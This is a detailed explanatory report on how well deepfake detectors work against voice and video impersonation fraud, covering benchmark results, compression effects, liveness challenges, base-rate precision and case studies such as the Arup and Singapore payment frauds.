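Artifact detection rests on five assumptions, which Ho and colleagues set out in their October paper. Four are about the traces a generator leaves, and the fifth is that those traces reach the detector. No detector needs all of the first four, and losing one kind of trace doesn't make video or sound useless as evidence.

The oldest assumption behind artifact detectors is that a fake face has a seam. A traditional face swap generates only the face and pastes it onto a real frame. The two parts differ in grain, sharpness and lighting, so a boundary remains even after software has blended the edges. A detector called Face X-ray searches for this boundary, which doesn't exist when a diffusion model, the kind of generator behind many current video tools, creates the whole frame. The assumption has held up better on live calls. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc,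 Drtil and colleagues, 2026) lists errors at the edge of the swapped area among the remaining faults of real-time face-swap tools, along with flicker and trouble with objects in front of the face.

Generators can also leave traces in a picture's fine detail. Many start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps to full size. According to von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, these steps fail to reproduce the mix of coarse and fine patterns found in natural pictures. They can leave a faint checkerboard that viewers miss but that software can detect by separating the picture into repeating patterns of different widths (its frequencies). F3-Net is a detector that works this way. Newer systems combine several kinds of generator and so leave different patterns, which later editing or re-encoding changes again. When Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested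 F3-Net on political deepfakes from social media, its AUC was 0.72 for images but only 0.57 for video, not far above guessing.

Early fake videos flickered because the software generated each frame separately. Small errors varied between frames, so the skin shimmered and the face drifted slightly away from the person's features. FTCN, a detector from 2021, looks for these changes by following each spot in the picture over time. Current video generators take neighbouring frames into account, and other software can smooth out much of the remaining flicker.

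Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin of a real face and changes its colour, too slightly for people to see but enough for a camera to record. Older generators did not reproduce this rhythm consistently, and a detector called FakeCatcher looks for the inconsistencies. Other detectors have used blinking or gaze. Ho and colleagues report that high-resolution generators can now preserve or imitate these signals.

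Every detector depends on the fifth assumption, that the traces survive compression. Phone and video software saves bandwidth by discarding detail that people hardly notice, and the traces consist mostly of such detail. *DiffFake* (2025), which describes a video detector that compares pairs of images, finds that heavy compression largely destroys the artifacts. But in *Celeb-DF++* (2025), a large benchmark of fake videos, average video-level performance fell by 2.2% under one level of compression and by 7.5% under a stronger one. Tests of that kind don't cover poor meeting connections, which also drop data and change resolution mid-sentence. Help Net Security calls survival through Zoom, Teams or a social media upload the least tested and most fragile of the five assumptions.

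### Suspicious clips from 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media that people had been unsure about. The media came from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site where journalists, and later the general public, could submit suspicious clips, and from X posts that users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven labellers searched for the original material, consulted fact-checkers and looked for signs of AI, and they excluded anything whose authenticity they could not determine.

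The team ran three open-source detectors for each type of media and compared the results with the same detectors' scores on the datasets in their original publications. They also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies, in the versions available in December 2024.

| Media | Open-source AUC, original tests | Open-source AUC, 2024 media | Average fall reported | Best commercial AUC | Best commercial accuracy |
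|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 50% | 0.79 | 78% |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 48% | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 45% | 0.90 | 82% |

An AUC that falls by half from a perfect score ends up at 0.5, which is no better than guessing, so the open-source detectors had lost nearly all their ability to tell real from fake. (The paper reports a 50% drop for video, but the scores it lists for the three video models work out to 41%.) The best commercial systems did much better, though none of the 22 reached 90% accuracy. The audio figure probably overstates the commercial systems' accuracy, because the labels depended partly on the products being tested. When the labellers could not trace a recording, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

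The paper concludes that commercial systems have not caught up with human forensic analysts, whose accuracy it estimates at 90% or more. That figure was inferred from how often the team leader, checking a tenth of the labels, disagreed with a colleague (6.6% of the time for video, 7.9% for audio and 9% for images), not from a test of the analysts. The analysts could also search the web for the original clip, which doesn't help with a live phone call.

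Some of the errors would matter on calls. Accuracy was 31% lower on videos that mixed real and fake faces, as a group meeting with one impostor would. Even after retraining on part of the collection, audio detectors missed more fakes when there was background music, which a fraudster can easily play. But users often submitted these clips because they were hard to judge, so everyday fakes may be easier to detect.

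### How detectors did on newer generators

Later tests mostly confirm the weakness for images and video. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, created more than 500,000 high-quality deepfake images, and fewer than half of the detectors they tested scored an AUC above 0.60.

Commercial tools again beat free ones on images when Lin and colleagues tested them in September 2025. Reality Defender labelled 93.5% of the political images correctly. Video was harder, and the best of three commercial video tools, Hive Moderation, had an AUC of 0.78 but labelled only 45% of the clips correctly because its threshold was wrong for this material. All three were less accurate than labelling every clip fake, which does well when most clips are fake. GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model, reached an AUC of 0.85 on the same videos. Lin and colleagues note that such models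 can look up information online. That could help with a well-known political clip that has been in the news, but not with a private call from Martin.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most current evidence on video. It tested nine recent detectors on clips of one person speaking in public, made with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on Celeb-DF++, but from 0.44 to 0.70 on the new clips. One detector had an AUC of about 0.35 on clips from commercial generators, so it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real videos.

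All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, so the test shows how detectors perform when nobody updates them. The clips were silent, five seconds long and generated in advance. They resemble a fake press statement more than a live call, although a prerecorded fake meeting like Arup's could use similar video.

Von Stryk and Keuper measured how many fakes twelve image detectors would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms. With thresholds that flagged 1% of genuine pictures, no detector caught more than 3.8% of modern AI images. With thresholds that flagged 5%, the best detector caught only 13.5%.

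Von Stryk and Keuper also found that a detector's false-alarm rate can look low because its threshold was set on old data. Several detectors flagged no more than 11% of real smartphone photos when the thresholds came from an older set of fakes. When the researchers reset the thresholds on modern images by the same rule, those detectors flagged between 17% and 91%. These figures are for photos and don't carry over to calls, but a call detector with an old threshold could have the same problem.

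Results for speech are much better. The detector in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) was 95.5% accurate on recordings in 2021 and 94.5% accurate in 2026, when the test covered 138 ways of faking a voice. Accuracy fell to about 84% on diffusion models and on systems that produce speech piece by piece, as a chatbot produces text. The second type dominates open-source voice software, so the lower figure may be closer to what a company should expect. In *DetectZoo* (2026), a large pretrained speech model had an equal error rate of 1.2% on an older collection of deepfakes from the internet. Detectors can recognise many cloned voices in clear recordings, but phone calls are rarely that clear.

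### Phone lines and quiet listeners

Many mobile phone codecs (the software that compresses and restores speech) send a compact description of the sound wave, from which the other phone rebuilds an approximation. *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) explains that this process suppresses unusual sound patterns and that repairing lost data has a similar effect. Together they can smooth away the subtle traces of forgery.

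*Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) measured the effect of compression on deepfake detection under seven codec conditions. A simple detector that used 36 voice features had an equal error rate of 9.5% when conditions matched its training and 23.5% when they didn't. The rate for a version with only four features, all related to the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, mainly because it started higher. Large neural detectors make fewer errors than either, so these figures show how much a phone line can hurt a detector but are a poor guide to the best achievable performance.

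Besides hiding fakes, compression can make detectors mistake genuine speech for fake. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, studied codecs that use neural networks to compress sound. At low data rates, two of them mainly caused this error, while with a third the detectors had more trouble with fakes. The team also adjusted a codec to preserve forensic traces at the same data rate, which improved the results of several detectors. Dana would benefit only if phone and meeting companies adopted a codec like it.

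Noise removal can cause false alarms too. The detector in *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing audio detectors, labelled 82% of genuine speech as fake after software had removed the noise. Meeting apps often process sound in a similar way, so a detector could flag a real executive calling from a noisy airport. The *AUDDT* detector was also only 8.7% accurate on a set of replayed recordings, and an attacker needs no skill to play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker into a phone. These results come from one detector, and others may do better.

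Researchers have started to build training data for these conditions. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) describes more than 60,000 samples made by feeding synthetic speech directly into phone calls or playing it through a loudspeaker. The researchers also collected recordings of real calls, some of them fraudulent, for testing.

Video detectors have a different problem in meetings. Most participants are silent most of the time, and detectors tend to mistake silent people for fakes more often than speaking ones. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (Cascone, Cascone and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on four-second clips of genuine conversations, including four-person meetings. On two-person conversations from YouTube, the typical detector flagged 7.4% of clips of silent people and 2.8% of clips of the same people speaking, even after the team had reset the thresholds for that footage.

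Cascone and colleagues trace the difference to the FaceForensics++ dataset. Most of its fakes move their mouths less than the real people do, and hardly any of the real people sit and listen, so a detector can learn to treat a still mouth as a sign of forgery. A fraudster could exploit this. When the researchers gave fake videos lively lip movements instead of still mouths, one leading detector's detection rate fell from 93.5% to 50.3%. They could correct the scores for mouth movement, but the correction didn't transfer reliably between collections of conversations.

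At the end of 2026, speech detectors work well on clear recordings from many voice generators and noticeably worse on phone audio. Video detectors trained only on older fakes do little better than guessing on fakes from the newest generators. There are too few independent tests on actual Zoom or Teams calls to give a trustworthy accuracy figure for them.

### Retraining and combining detectors

Supporters of better detection reply, reasonably, that a detector trained on 2019 fakes shouldn't be expected to recognise those of 2026. When Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source models on 60% of their collection and tested them on the rest, the best video model's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.82 and the best audio model's from 0.58 to 0.92. These two models reached accuracies of 75% and 86%, close to those of the best commercial systems. Image models improved much less, perhaps because there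 were fewer images to learn from.

However, the test clips came from the same year and the same users as the training clips. A fraudster may use a generator released after the detector's last update. To test this harder case, Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips from one new generator, then tested it on that generator and all the others. The results depended heavily on which generator they used for retraining.

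| Clips used for training | Average AUC | AUC on Veo 3.1 | AUC on Kling 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ (no retraining) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Training on HunyuanVideo clips made the detector very good at recognising clips from Google's Veo 3.1, even though it hadn't been trained on any, but didn't help with Kling 3.0. Training on LTX clips made it worse on average. So old training data explains much of the failure, but a vendor can't rely on adding clips from one or two new generators to fix it. The vendor has to keep collecting fakes from many generators, as the system in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* is meant to do, and accept that its detector will be weaker for a while after each new release.

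Another proposal is to check the audio as well as the video, which would help against cloned speech over genuine video, a method the fraudsters who targeted Arup may have used. The results depend on how a company combines the two checks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a video detector catches 60% of fake calls and an audio detector 80%, that each flags 1% of genuine calls, and that their errors are independent. If the company flags a call when either detector does, it catches 92% of the fakes but also flags 2% of genuine calls. If it requires both, it catches only 48% of the fakes but flags one genuine call in 10,000.

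On real calls, the errors of audio and video detectors won't be independent, because a bad connection degrades sound and picture together. Combining the two also doesn't fix the problem of old training data. In Chandra and colleagues' tests, open-source models that analyse both did about as badly as the rest. Voice calls have no picture to check.

### Asking the caller to turn their head

An active challenge makes the caller do something a fake will have trouble with. Any unexpected instruction is enough to expose a recording. A live face swap copies the movements of the person behind it, so the challenge has to involve something the software renders badly.

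Firc and colleagues tested detection in 108 live sessions with six volunteers. In 72 of them, the volunteer wore someone else's face, using one of two free tools, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then made a random series of gestures, usually six, such as turning the head, smiling or covering the mouth. A detector that had not been trained on either tool scored an AUC of 0.878 while people held still and averaged 0.988 across the gestures.

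Most of the benefit seems to come from using several gestures. Turning or leaning the head gave higher scores than holding still against both tools, but with only six volunteers the difference could be due to chance. Smiling and similar expressions made no clear difference. Covering part of the face made detection worse against FaceFusion, lowering the AUC from 0.910 to 0.840. This may be because FaceFusion was running with a feature that keeps a hand visible in front of the fake face, but the team didn't test it with the feature off. Fakes also took about a second longer to complete a gesture, which is a useful extra clue, though the delay depends on the attacker's equipment.

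The full system let through 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%), which is a high rate of turning away real executives. With so few sessions, the true rates could be quite different. The team also left out sessions in which someone ran out of time.

Changing the light on the caller works on a similar principle. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing* (2022) describes software that displays a pattern on the caller's screen and checks for its reflection in the caller's eyes. An earlier method checked for changes of light on the whole face, which made it more sensitive to room lighting. *Shaking the Fake* (2024) reports over 95.2% accuracy in less than five seconds for a method that makes the caller's phone vibrate and checks whether the picture responds as a real one would. This method doesn't work if the fraudster calls from a desktop computer,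 because it can't make the computer vibrate.

Challenges can also be used on voice calls. In *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023) raised detection accuracy from 71% to between 91% and 100%, depending on what they asked the caller to do. The challenges in *PITCH* (2024) include whispering, humming and talking while holding one's nose. Voice generators have improved a great deal since then, so these tests need to be repeated on current ones.

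Dana might also hesitate to ask the chief executive to hold his nose. A challenge is more practical if the meeting software gives it to everyone who joins, so that no junior employee has to accuse anybody. Some methods avoid the awkwardness by asking nothing of the caller. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes one that tracks where a person looks during a two-person call. It was 82.5% accurate against two real-time deepfake methods, well below the results of the best challenges.

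### How many alarms would be real

Attacks are rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

Here π is the base rate (the share of all calls that are attacks), *T* is the true positive rate and *F* is the false positive rate. The numerator is the share of calls that are attacks and set off the alarm. The denominator adds the share of calls that are genuine but set it off. For simplicity, we assume that every attack uses a deepfake.

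Ho and colleagues work through an example with 100,000 interactions. If one in a thousand is an attack, there are 100 attacks and 99,900 genuine calls. A detector with *T* = 90% and *F* = 1% catches 90 attacks and flags 999 genuine calls, so its precision is 90/1,089, or 8.3%. Staff would get about eleven false alarms for every attack caught. The next table keeps *T* at 90% and varies *F* and the proportion of interactions that are attacks.

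| Base rate π | False positive rate *F* | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |

Catching more fakes hardly raises precision. With π at 0.1% and *F* at 1%, a detector that caught all 100 attacks would have a precision of only 9.1%. For half of the alarms to be real at that base rate, the detector could flag no more than about one in 1,100 genuine calls.

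The 1% in the example may be optimistic. In Cascone and colleagues' study, the typical detector flagged 7.4% of four-second clips of silent listeners. An hour-long meeting contains 900 such clips for each participant, so a product that raised the alarm at the first suspicious clip would interrupt nearly every long meeting. A product therefore has to average its scores over a longer stretch, which delays the warning.

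A company can improve precision without a better detector by checking only the calls that matter most. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 calls include a request for a large payment, and 80 of the 100 attacks are among them (both figures are invented). The base rate among those calls is 4%, forty times the rate among all calls.

| Calls checked | Attacks among them | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
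|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 2,000 with a large payment request | 80 | 72 | 19 | 79% |

The company can no longer catch the other 20 attacks, but nearly four in five alarms are now real. It also has to link the call to the payment. At Arup, the fraudsters sent further payment instructions by instant message after the meeting, so software triggered only by the mention of a sum during the call might have checked nothing.

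A narrower focus doesn't make up for a poor detector. With the error rates that Firc and colleagues measured for their full system, the same 2,000 calls would produce about 78 true alarms and 213 false ones, a precision of 27%. That may still be acceptable when a false alarm requires no more than a callback.

Using the detector to decide which callbacks to skip is harder to justify. At *T* = 90% and *F* = 1%, Dana's company would make 91 callbacks instead of 2,000, but 8 of the 1,909 calls the detector didn't flag would be attacks, or about one in 240. On the earlier callback figures, ringing back about a £180,000 payment is worthwhile when more than one request in 4,500 is fraudulent. Dana should therefore still ring Martin even if the detector doesn't flag the call. The detector would have to catch about 99.5% of attacks before that callback wasted money.

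## What a perfect detector would still miss

Suppose Dana's company buys a detector that is never wrong, whatever generator the fraudster used and however bad the phone line is. No detector in the published tests comes close to this, but assuming it rules out poor accuracy as the cause of any remaining frauds.

Some attacks contain no synthetic media, like the text on Dana's phone. In others, the fake reaches Dana on a channel the detector doesn't monitor, such as a WhatsApp call to a private phone. An alert can also come after Dana has already paid. Even an alert that comes in time won't stop the attack if Dana pays anyway or nobody follows it up.

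### Putting numbers on the argument

Ho and colleagues describe in words how a correct detection can fail to prevent a fraud. Writing the steps as probabilities makes it easier to see how much each one matters. Take only the attacks that would succeed if the company had no detector. The share that the detector prevents is

$$P(\text{prevented}) = P(M)\times P(D\mid M)\times P(T\mid M,D)\times P(S\mid M,D,T)$$

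*M* means that the attack puts synthetic media on a monitored channel, *D* that the detector flags it, *T* that an alert reaches someone before the decision point, and *S* that the alert stops the payment. The vertical bar means "given that", so *P(D | M)* is the share of monitored fakes that the detector catches. Benchmarks are meant to estimate this factor, which equals 1 for a perfect detector.

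In an invented example, 1,000 attacks would succeed without a detector. Synthetic media appears on a monitored channel in 300 of them. The detector flags all 300, an alert comes in time in 80% of those cases, and 75% of the timely alerts stop the payment.

| What happens with a perfect detector | Attacks |
|---|---|
| The attack contains no synthetic media | 600 |
| The synthetic media is on an unmonitored channel | 100 |
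| The alert comes after the decision point | 60 |
| The alert comes in time but the payment goes ahead | 60 |
| The alert stops the payment | 180 |

The perfect detector prevents 18% of the frauds. A detector that caught only 80% of the monitored fakes would prevent 14.4%, or 36 fewer frauds in every 1,000. The company could keep this weaker detector and have its payment system hold any payment connected with an alert until someone had called back. If that stopped every payment with a timely alert, the weaker detector would prevent 19.2% of the frauds, slightly more than the perfect one does when staff decide for themselves.

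With different numbers, improving detection can be the better option. If 900 of the 1,000 attacks put a fake on a monitored channel, perfecting the detector would save 108 victims instead of 36. But alerts from even a perfect detector cannot stop a larger share of attacks than *P(M)*.

The conditions after each bar matter too. A company can't estimate *P(S | M, D, T)* by measuring how often staff heed a warning on an ordinary afternoon, because that probability applies to staff who have just been talking to someone who sounds like the chief executive.

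The calculation may also underestimate the detector's benefit. A perfect detector never mislabels a genuine voice, so Dana would have more reason to believe its alerts, and *S* might become more likely. Fraudsters would also change their methods. If the 400 attackers who use synthetic media switched to plain text, *P(M)* would fall to zero and the detector would never raise an alarm. But text may persuade fewer people, and it didn't persuade the Arup employee at first. If only half of the 400 still succeeded, the detector would have prevented 200 losses by deterrence, which the formula doesn't include.

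### The Arup call with a perfect detector

The first message to the Arup employee and the payment instructions after the meeting were text, so a perfect deepfake detector would not have flagged them. It would have flagged the fake voices in the group call if it was running on the service and device the employee used. Nobody has reported which service or device that was. The fraudsters sent the invitation, so they may have had some choice over both.

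An alert during the call would have come before any of the 15 transfers. By most reports, the employee made them over about a week, so even a message to Arup's security team the next morning might have saved most of the money. The transfers averaged HK$13.3 million each, so stopping after the third would have saved about HK$160 million.

If a detector had flagged the fake in time, the outcome would have depended on the response to the alert. There is good reason to think the alert would have worked, because the employee had already suspected phishing, and a warning beside the finance chief's face would have reinforced that suspicion just as seeing familiar faces was easing it. But the fraudsters could have tried to explain the warning away, perhaps by blaming the connection or claiming that head office was trying out new avatar software. An employee who had just seen several colleagues might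 have accepted that, especially after being told to keep the deal secret.

An alert that also went to the security team would not have depended on one employee who had been told to keep quiet. If it had also put large payments on hold, it would hardly have mattered whether the employee believed the call was real.

The Arup case illustrates why a company should decide in advance who receives an alert and what happens to the payment. It is a poor example of fakes evading detection, since nobody has reported that a detector was running on the call.

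Two later frauds in Singapore also left time for an alert to work. In one, described in the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore and Hong Kong Police Force recover over $670000 in a scam* (2025), a finance director received a WhatsApp message on 24 March 2025 from someone posing as his chief financial officer. A supposed lawyer then phoned to stress confidentiality. According to Mothership's *Finance director in S'pore transfers S$670,000 to scammers who used deepfake* (2025), he joined a Zoom call with deepfakes of the chief executive and other executives on 25 March and paid more than US$499,000 the next day. The police release instead seems to place the call on 26 March, which would have left less time.

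In May 2026 a man in Singapore joined a Zoom call with what appeared to be Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and other officials. The Star's *Man in Singapore loses more than RM15mil* (2026) reports that all of these officials were deepfakes and that the scammers contacted him on WhatsApp after the meeting to have him transfer at least S$4.9 million. A perfect detector in Zoom could have warned him before he paid. A detector installed on his employer's equipment would not have helped if he took the call at home.

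An alert that comes after the payment may still be useful. The finance director realised on 27 March that he had been deceived, when the scammer asked for another US$1.4 million. By then the first payment had moved to Hong Kong, but police there and in Singapore withheld it the following day. For a company, a detector that reviews recordings overnight is much worse than one that interrupts the call, but it may still let the police act sooner.

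### Large frauds without a deepfake

On 1 October 2026 a petrochemical company in Singapore received an email that seemed to come from a business partner and gave new bank details for a payment. Staff noticed discrepancies in the payment documents, according to AsiaOne's *Police recover $16.4m lost by petrochemical company to business email compromise scam* (2026). The fraudsters then produced an authorisation letter with the partner's signature and stamp, and on 13 October the company sent US$12.8 million to an account in Cambodia. It discovered the fraud on 26 October, when the real partner said no payment had arrived.

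Xinhua's *12.8 mln USD recovered in business email compromise scam targeting Singapore firm* (2026) reports that the attackers used email spoofing, which makes a message appear to come from someone else. The published accounts mention no synthetic voice or video. Like the Arup video call, the letter reassured staff who had already seen that something was wrong. They had twelve days between the email and the payment to call the partner on a number they already had.

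An even simpler trick cost another company more than Arup lost. In July 2024 a Singapore commodities firm received a payment request from an email address that differed from its supplier's by one character. Four days later the firm sent $42.3 million to an account in Timor-Leste, according to The Record's *Singapore police wrest back $41 million stolen from commodities firm*. It discovered the fraud when the real supplier complained that it hadn't been paid.

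The Singapore Police Force's *Operation Frontier+ III* (2026) describes a similar fraud from April 2026. A commodity trading firm received an email from an address with two letters swapped in a supplier's domain name, and sent US$6.6 million to Oman the next day.

Meeting software also carries text. *‘Do it now’* (Chua, 2026) reports that scammers impersonating a firm's chairman in a Microsoft Teams chat almost obtained S$120,000. A deepfake detector built into Teams would have had no faces or voices to examine.

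The biggest of the recent Singapore cases is harder to classify. On 9 April 2026 the chief executive of a Singapore-based company took a WhatsApp call from someone posing as the chairman of the firm's headquarters, who told him to take charge of an acquisition. The chief executive had his chief financial officer arrange the money, and between 13 and 17 April the company transferred US$36.3 million. (The police figures for its Luxembourg and Singapore businesses add up to US$36.8 million.) On 17 April he asked the real chairman about the acquisition and discovered the fraud.

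The police have not said whether the caller cloned the chairman's voice, so this case can't be counted as either a deepfake fraud or a fraud without one. The caller could have been a good mimic, or the chief executive may not have known the chairman's voice very well. If the voice was cloned, a warning from a perfect detector on the chief executive's phone would have left four days to stop the first transfer.

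A detector on the finance chief's phone could not have helped in either case, because his instructions came from the real chief executive, who believed them.

Fraudsters also use impersonation to obtain passwords. In a lawsuit filed in California in July 2025, the bleach maker Clorox alleged that a hacker phoned its help desk, run by the IT company Cognizant, and that an agent gave the hacker a password without checking who was calling. Clorox put the damage from the 2023 attack at about $380 million. Cognizant disputes responsibility and says Clorox hired it only for a narrow help-desk service. On Clorox's account, the caller didn't need to clone anyone's voice. Help-desk agents who serve thousands of employees wouldn't recognise most of their voices anyway.

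A perfect detector might even make such calls slightly more convincing. If the software displayed "genuine voice" during a human impostor's call, the label would be true, but an agent could easily think it also confirmed the caller's identity. It would be safer for the software to display nothing when it finds no synthetic media.

In the two large email frauds with fake suppliers and in the petrochemical case, the police recovered all or nearly all of the money. The Singapore Police Force's *International Cooperation Leading To The Biggest Recovery Of Over Usd 40 Million* (2024) reports the recovery in the fraud involving Timor-Leste. In the "chairman" case, police in Singapore and Hong Kong seized about US$20.8 million, or 57% of the total. Recoveries this large make the news, so they are a poor guide to how much the average victim gets back.

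### How common deepfakes are in fraud records

Hong Kong counts deepfake fraud separately, and its government recorded three cases in 2024, compared with 9,204 cases of telephone deception. A legislator cited police data showing 20,760 deception cases of all kinds in the first half of 2025, up 4.3% from a year earlier, in a question the government answered that October. That implies about 19,900 cases in the first half of 2024. The three deepfake cases recorded in all of 2024 equal less than 0.02% of that half-year total.

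Deepfakes look much more important by value. The two frauds with fake finance chiefs cost about HK$204 million, and the romance and cryptocurrency case involved more than HK$360 million, according to the Hong Kong government. The total, roughly HK$560 million, is about a fifth of the size of the HK$2.91 billion lost to telephone deception that year. It should not be read as a share of those losses, because the categories may not overlap and the cryptocurrency syndicate also targeted people on the mainland and elsewhere in Asia.

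The case count can be misleading, because the police recorded the syndicate's whole operation as one case, however many people it deceived.

In the FBI's 2025 figures for business email compromise, complaints that mentioned AI made up about 0.5% of the total and 1% of the $3.05 billion in losses. The average loss was about $224,000 in these complaints, compared with $122,000 in the others. A few large losses could explain the difference, but it is also consistent with criminals saving their more elaborate methods for bigger targets.

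The FBI sees the same undercount in investment fraud. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of more than $8.6 billion in losses, or about 7%, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million*. The bureau concludes that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved in scams". The higher share in investment fraud may reflect greater use of AI, or victims may recognise a fake celebrity advertisement more easily than a cloned voice on the phone.

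If the undercount for business email compromise is tenfold, and all of those cases involve deepfakes and appear on a monitored channel, *P(M)* would be 10% by value. With the invented figures for timing and response used earlier, a perfect detector would prevent 6% of losses, or about $180 million a year. That would cover substantial spending on software, but victims would still lose more than $2.8 billion.

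Singapore's statistics show rising fraud but not how much of it involves deepfakes. Chua reports that police there counted 262 cases of business email compromise in the first half of 2026, up from 156 a year earlier. By early December 2026, the year's count had reached at least 414 cases, with losses of at least S$63.9 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Business Email Compromise Scams* (2026). The loss total is probably incomplete, because the petrochemical, Oman and "chairman" frauds alone come to about S$71 million. The police may have left out the money that came from Luxembourg or some of what they recovered.

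None of these figures gives the share of deepfakes among attempts to obtain large company payments, which is what Dana's employer would most like to know. Most of Hong Kong's deception cases don't involve fake executives. Ho and colleagues want incident reports to record what the attacker asked for, when the victim decided and whether anything intervened. It would also help to record whether anyone had examined the voice or video, because otherwise an investigator can't tell a call that used no deepfake from one that nobody checked.

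### Synthetic media from honest people

A perfect detector would also flag people who aren't deceiving anyone. Meeting software can translate a speaker's words and play them in an imitation of the speaker's voice. Someone who has lost the ability to speak can use a voice clone made from old recordings, and an employee with a poor connection may appear as an avatar. The detector would correctly label all of these as synthetic, but treating every detection as fraud would cause false alarms.

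Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company receives 100,000 calls, of which 50 are attacks with a cloned voice and 2,000 are honest calls with a translated voice or an avatar. A perfect detector correctly flags all 2,050, but only 2.4% of its alarms are for attacks. The share was 8.3% for the imperfect detector in the earlier base-rate example, because nobody there used synthetic media honestly. If translated voices became as common as background blur, a "synthetic" label would barely help Dana recognize an attack.

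The definition of "synthetic" can also be unclear. Some software alters a speaker's eyes so that the speaker seems to look into the camera. Strictly speaking, the result would be a deepfake, because it shows the speaker doing something they did not do. Neural noise removal may rebuild parts of a voice without changing any words. Before building a perfect detector, someone would have to decide which of these changes it should flag.

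A company can reduce the problem by having its own software report when someone turns on translation. The detector could then ignore the synthetic voice on Martin's registered account and flag it anywhere else. But a fraudster calling from outside could claim to be using a translator, and if Dana often heard synthetic voices from customers, the claim would sound reasonable. Banning avatars and synthetic voices only in payment requests, as suggested earlier, would let people use translation in ordinary meetings.

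### Measuring prevention

To find out what a detector is worth, a company needs to measure what happens to the money. Ho and colleagues propose using scenarios instead of clips as the unit of evaluation. A scenario specifies the channel, the people's roles, the requested action, the decision point and when the exchange ends. Some scenarios are attacks, and others are genuine requests that resemble them, with the same urgency, senior caller or demand for payment.

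The attack prevention rate (APR), already mentioned in connection with callbacks, gives no credit for flagging an attack after Dana has paid. Its counterpart for legitimate requests is the benign pass-through rate (BPR), the share that go ahead without unnecessary intervention:

$$\text{BPR}=\frac{\text{genuine requests allowed to proceed}}{\text{all genuine requests}}$$ A company needs both, because a system that blocked every payment would have an APR of 100% and a BPR of zero. It also has to decide beforehand what "unnecessary" means. A two-minute callback before a £180,000 transfer may be acceptable, while the same call before every £20 expense claim would not be.

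The genuine scenarios used to test detectors should include translated voices and avatars. Without them, a media-forensic detector could score a BPR close to 100% that it wouldn't achieve in an international company. Conversely, Ho and colleagues point out that a test full of deliberately difficult genuine requests will make BPR look worse than it would be on normal traffic.

A defence can have a high APR even if most of the attacks would have failed without it. Suppose 700 of 1,000 attempted frauds would fail without a detector. If a detector prevents 18% of the other 300, it stops 54 more and the APR rises from 70% to 75.4%. The vendor could truthfully advertise that three-quarters of attacks on its customers failed, although its product stopped about one in twenty.

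APR also counts all completed frauds the same, however much money was lost. Arup lost its money in 15 transfers, and a defence that stopped the last 12 would have saved most of it. If a scenario counts as a failure once any money has gone, that defence scores the same as one that stopped nothing. For frauds with several payments, it would make sense to report the share of the money saved alongside APR.

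Timing has its own measure, the decision margin:

$$m = t_{\text{decision}} - t_{\text{intervention}}$$

If an alert appears at 3.25 and Dana can complete the payment at 3.40, the margin is 15 minutes. If it appears at 4.10, the margin is minus 30 minutes. A positive margin can still be too short, because thirty seconds is long enough to read a warning but not to reach Martin. The company should therefore compare the margin with the time its own check takes.

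A warning can be based on how a call reaches the customer, without any evidence from the conversation. Since 31 December 2024, Hong Kong mobile companies have had to play a voice alert to customers who receive a call from a newly activated local prepaid SIM card, according to the Hong Kong government. The alert plays whether the caller's voice is human or synthetic. But many honest people have new prepaid cards, so the alert alone is a weak sign of fraud, and it doesn't cover a WhatsApp call from abroad.

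### The proposed trial

Ho and colleagues recommend testing each scenario under four conditions, with comparable attacks and genuine requests in each: no automated defence, a media-forensic detector alone, interaction analysis alone, and both together. Researchers would separately record interventions, what recipients did and how each scenario ended. Comparing the first two conditions would show how many frauds the detector prevented, and comparing the second with the fourth would show what interaction analysis added.

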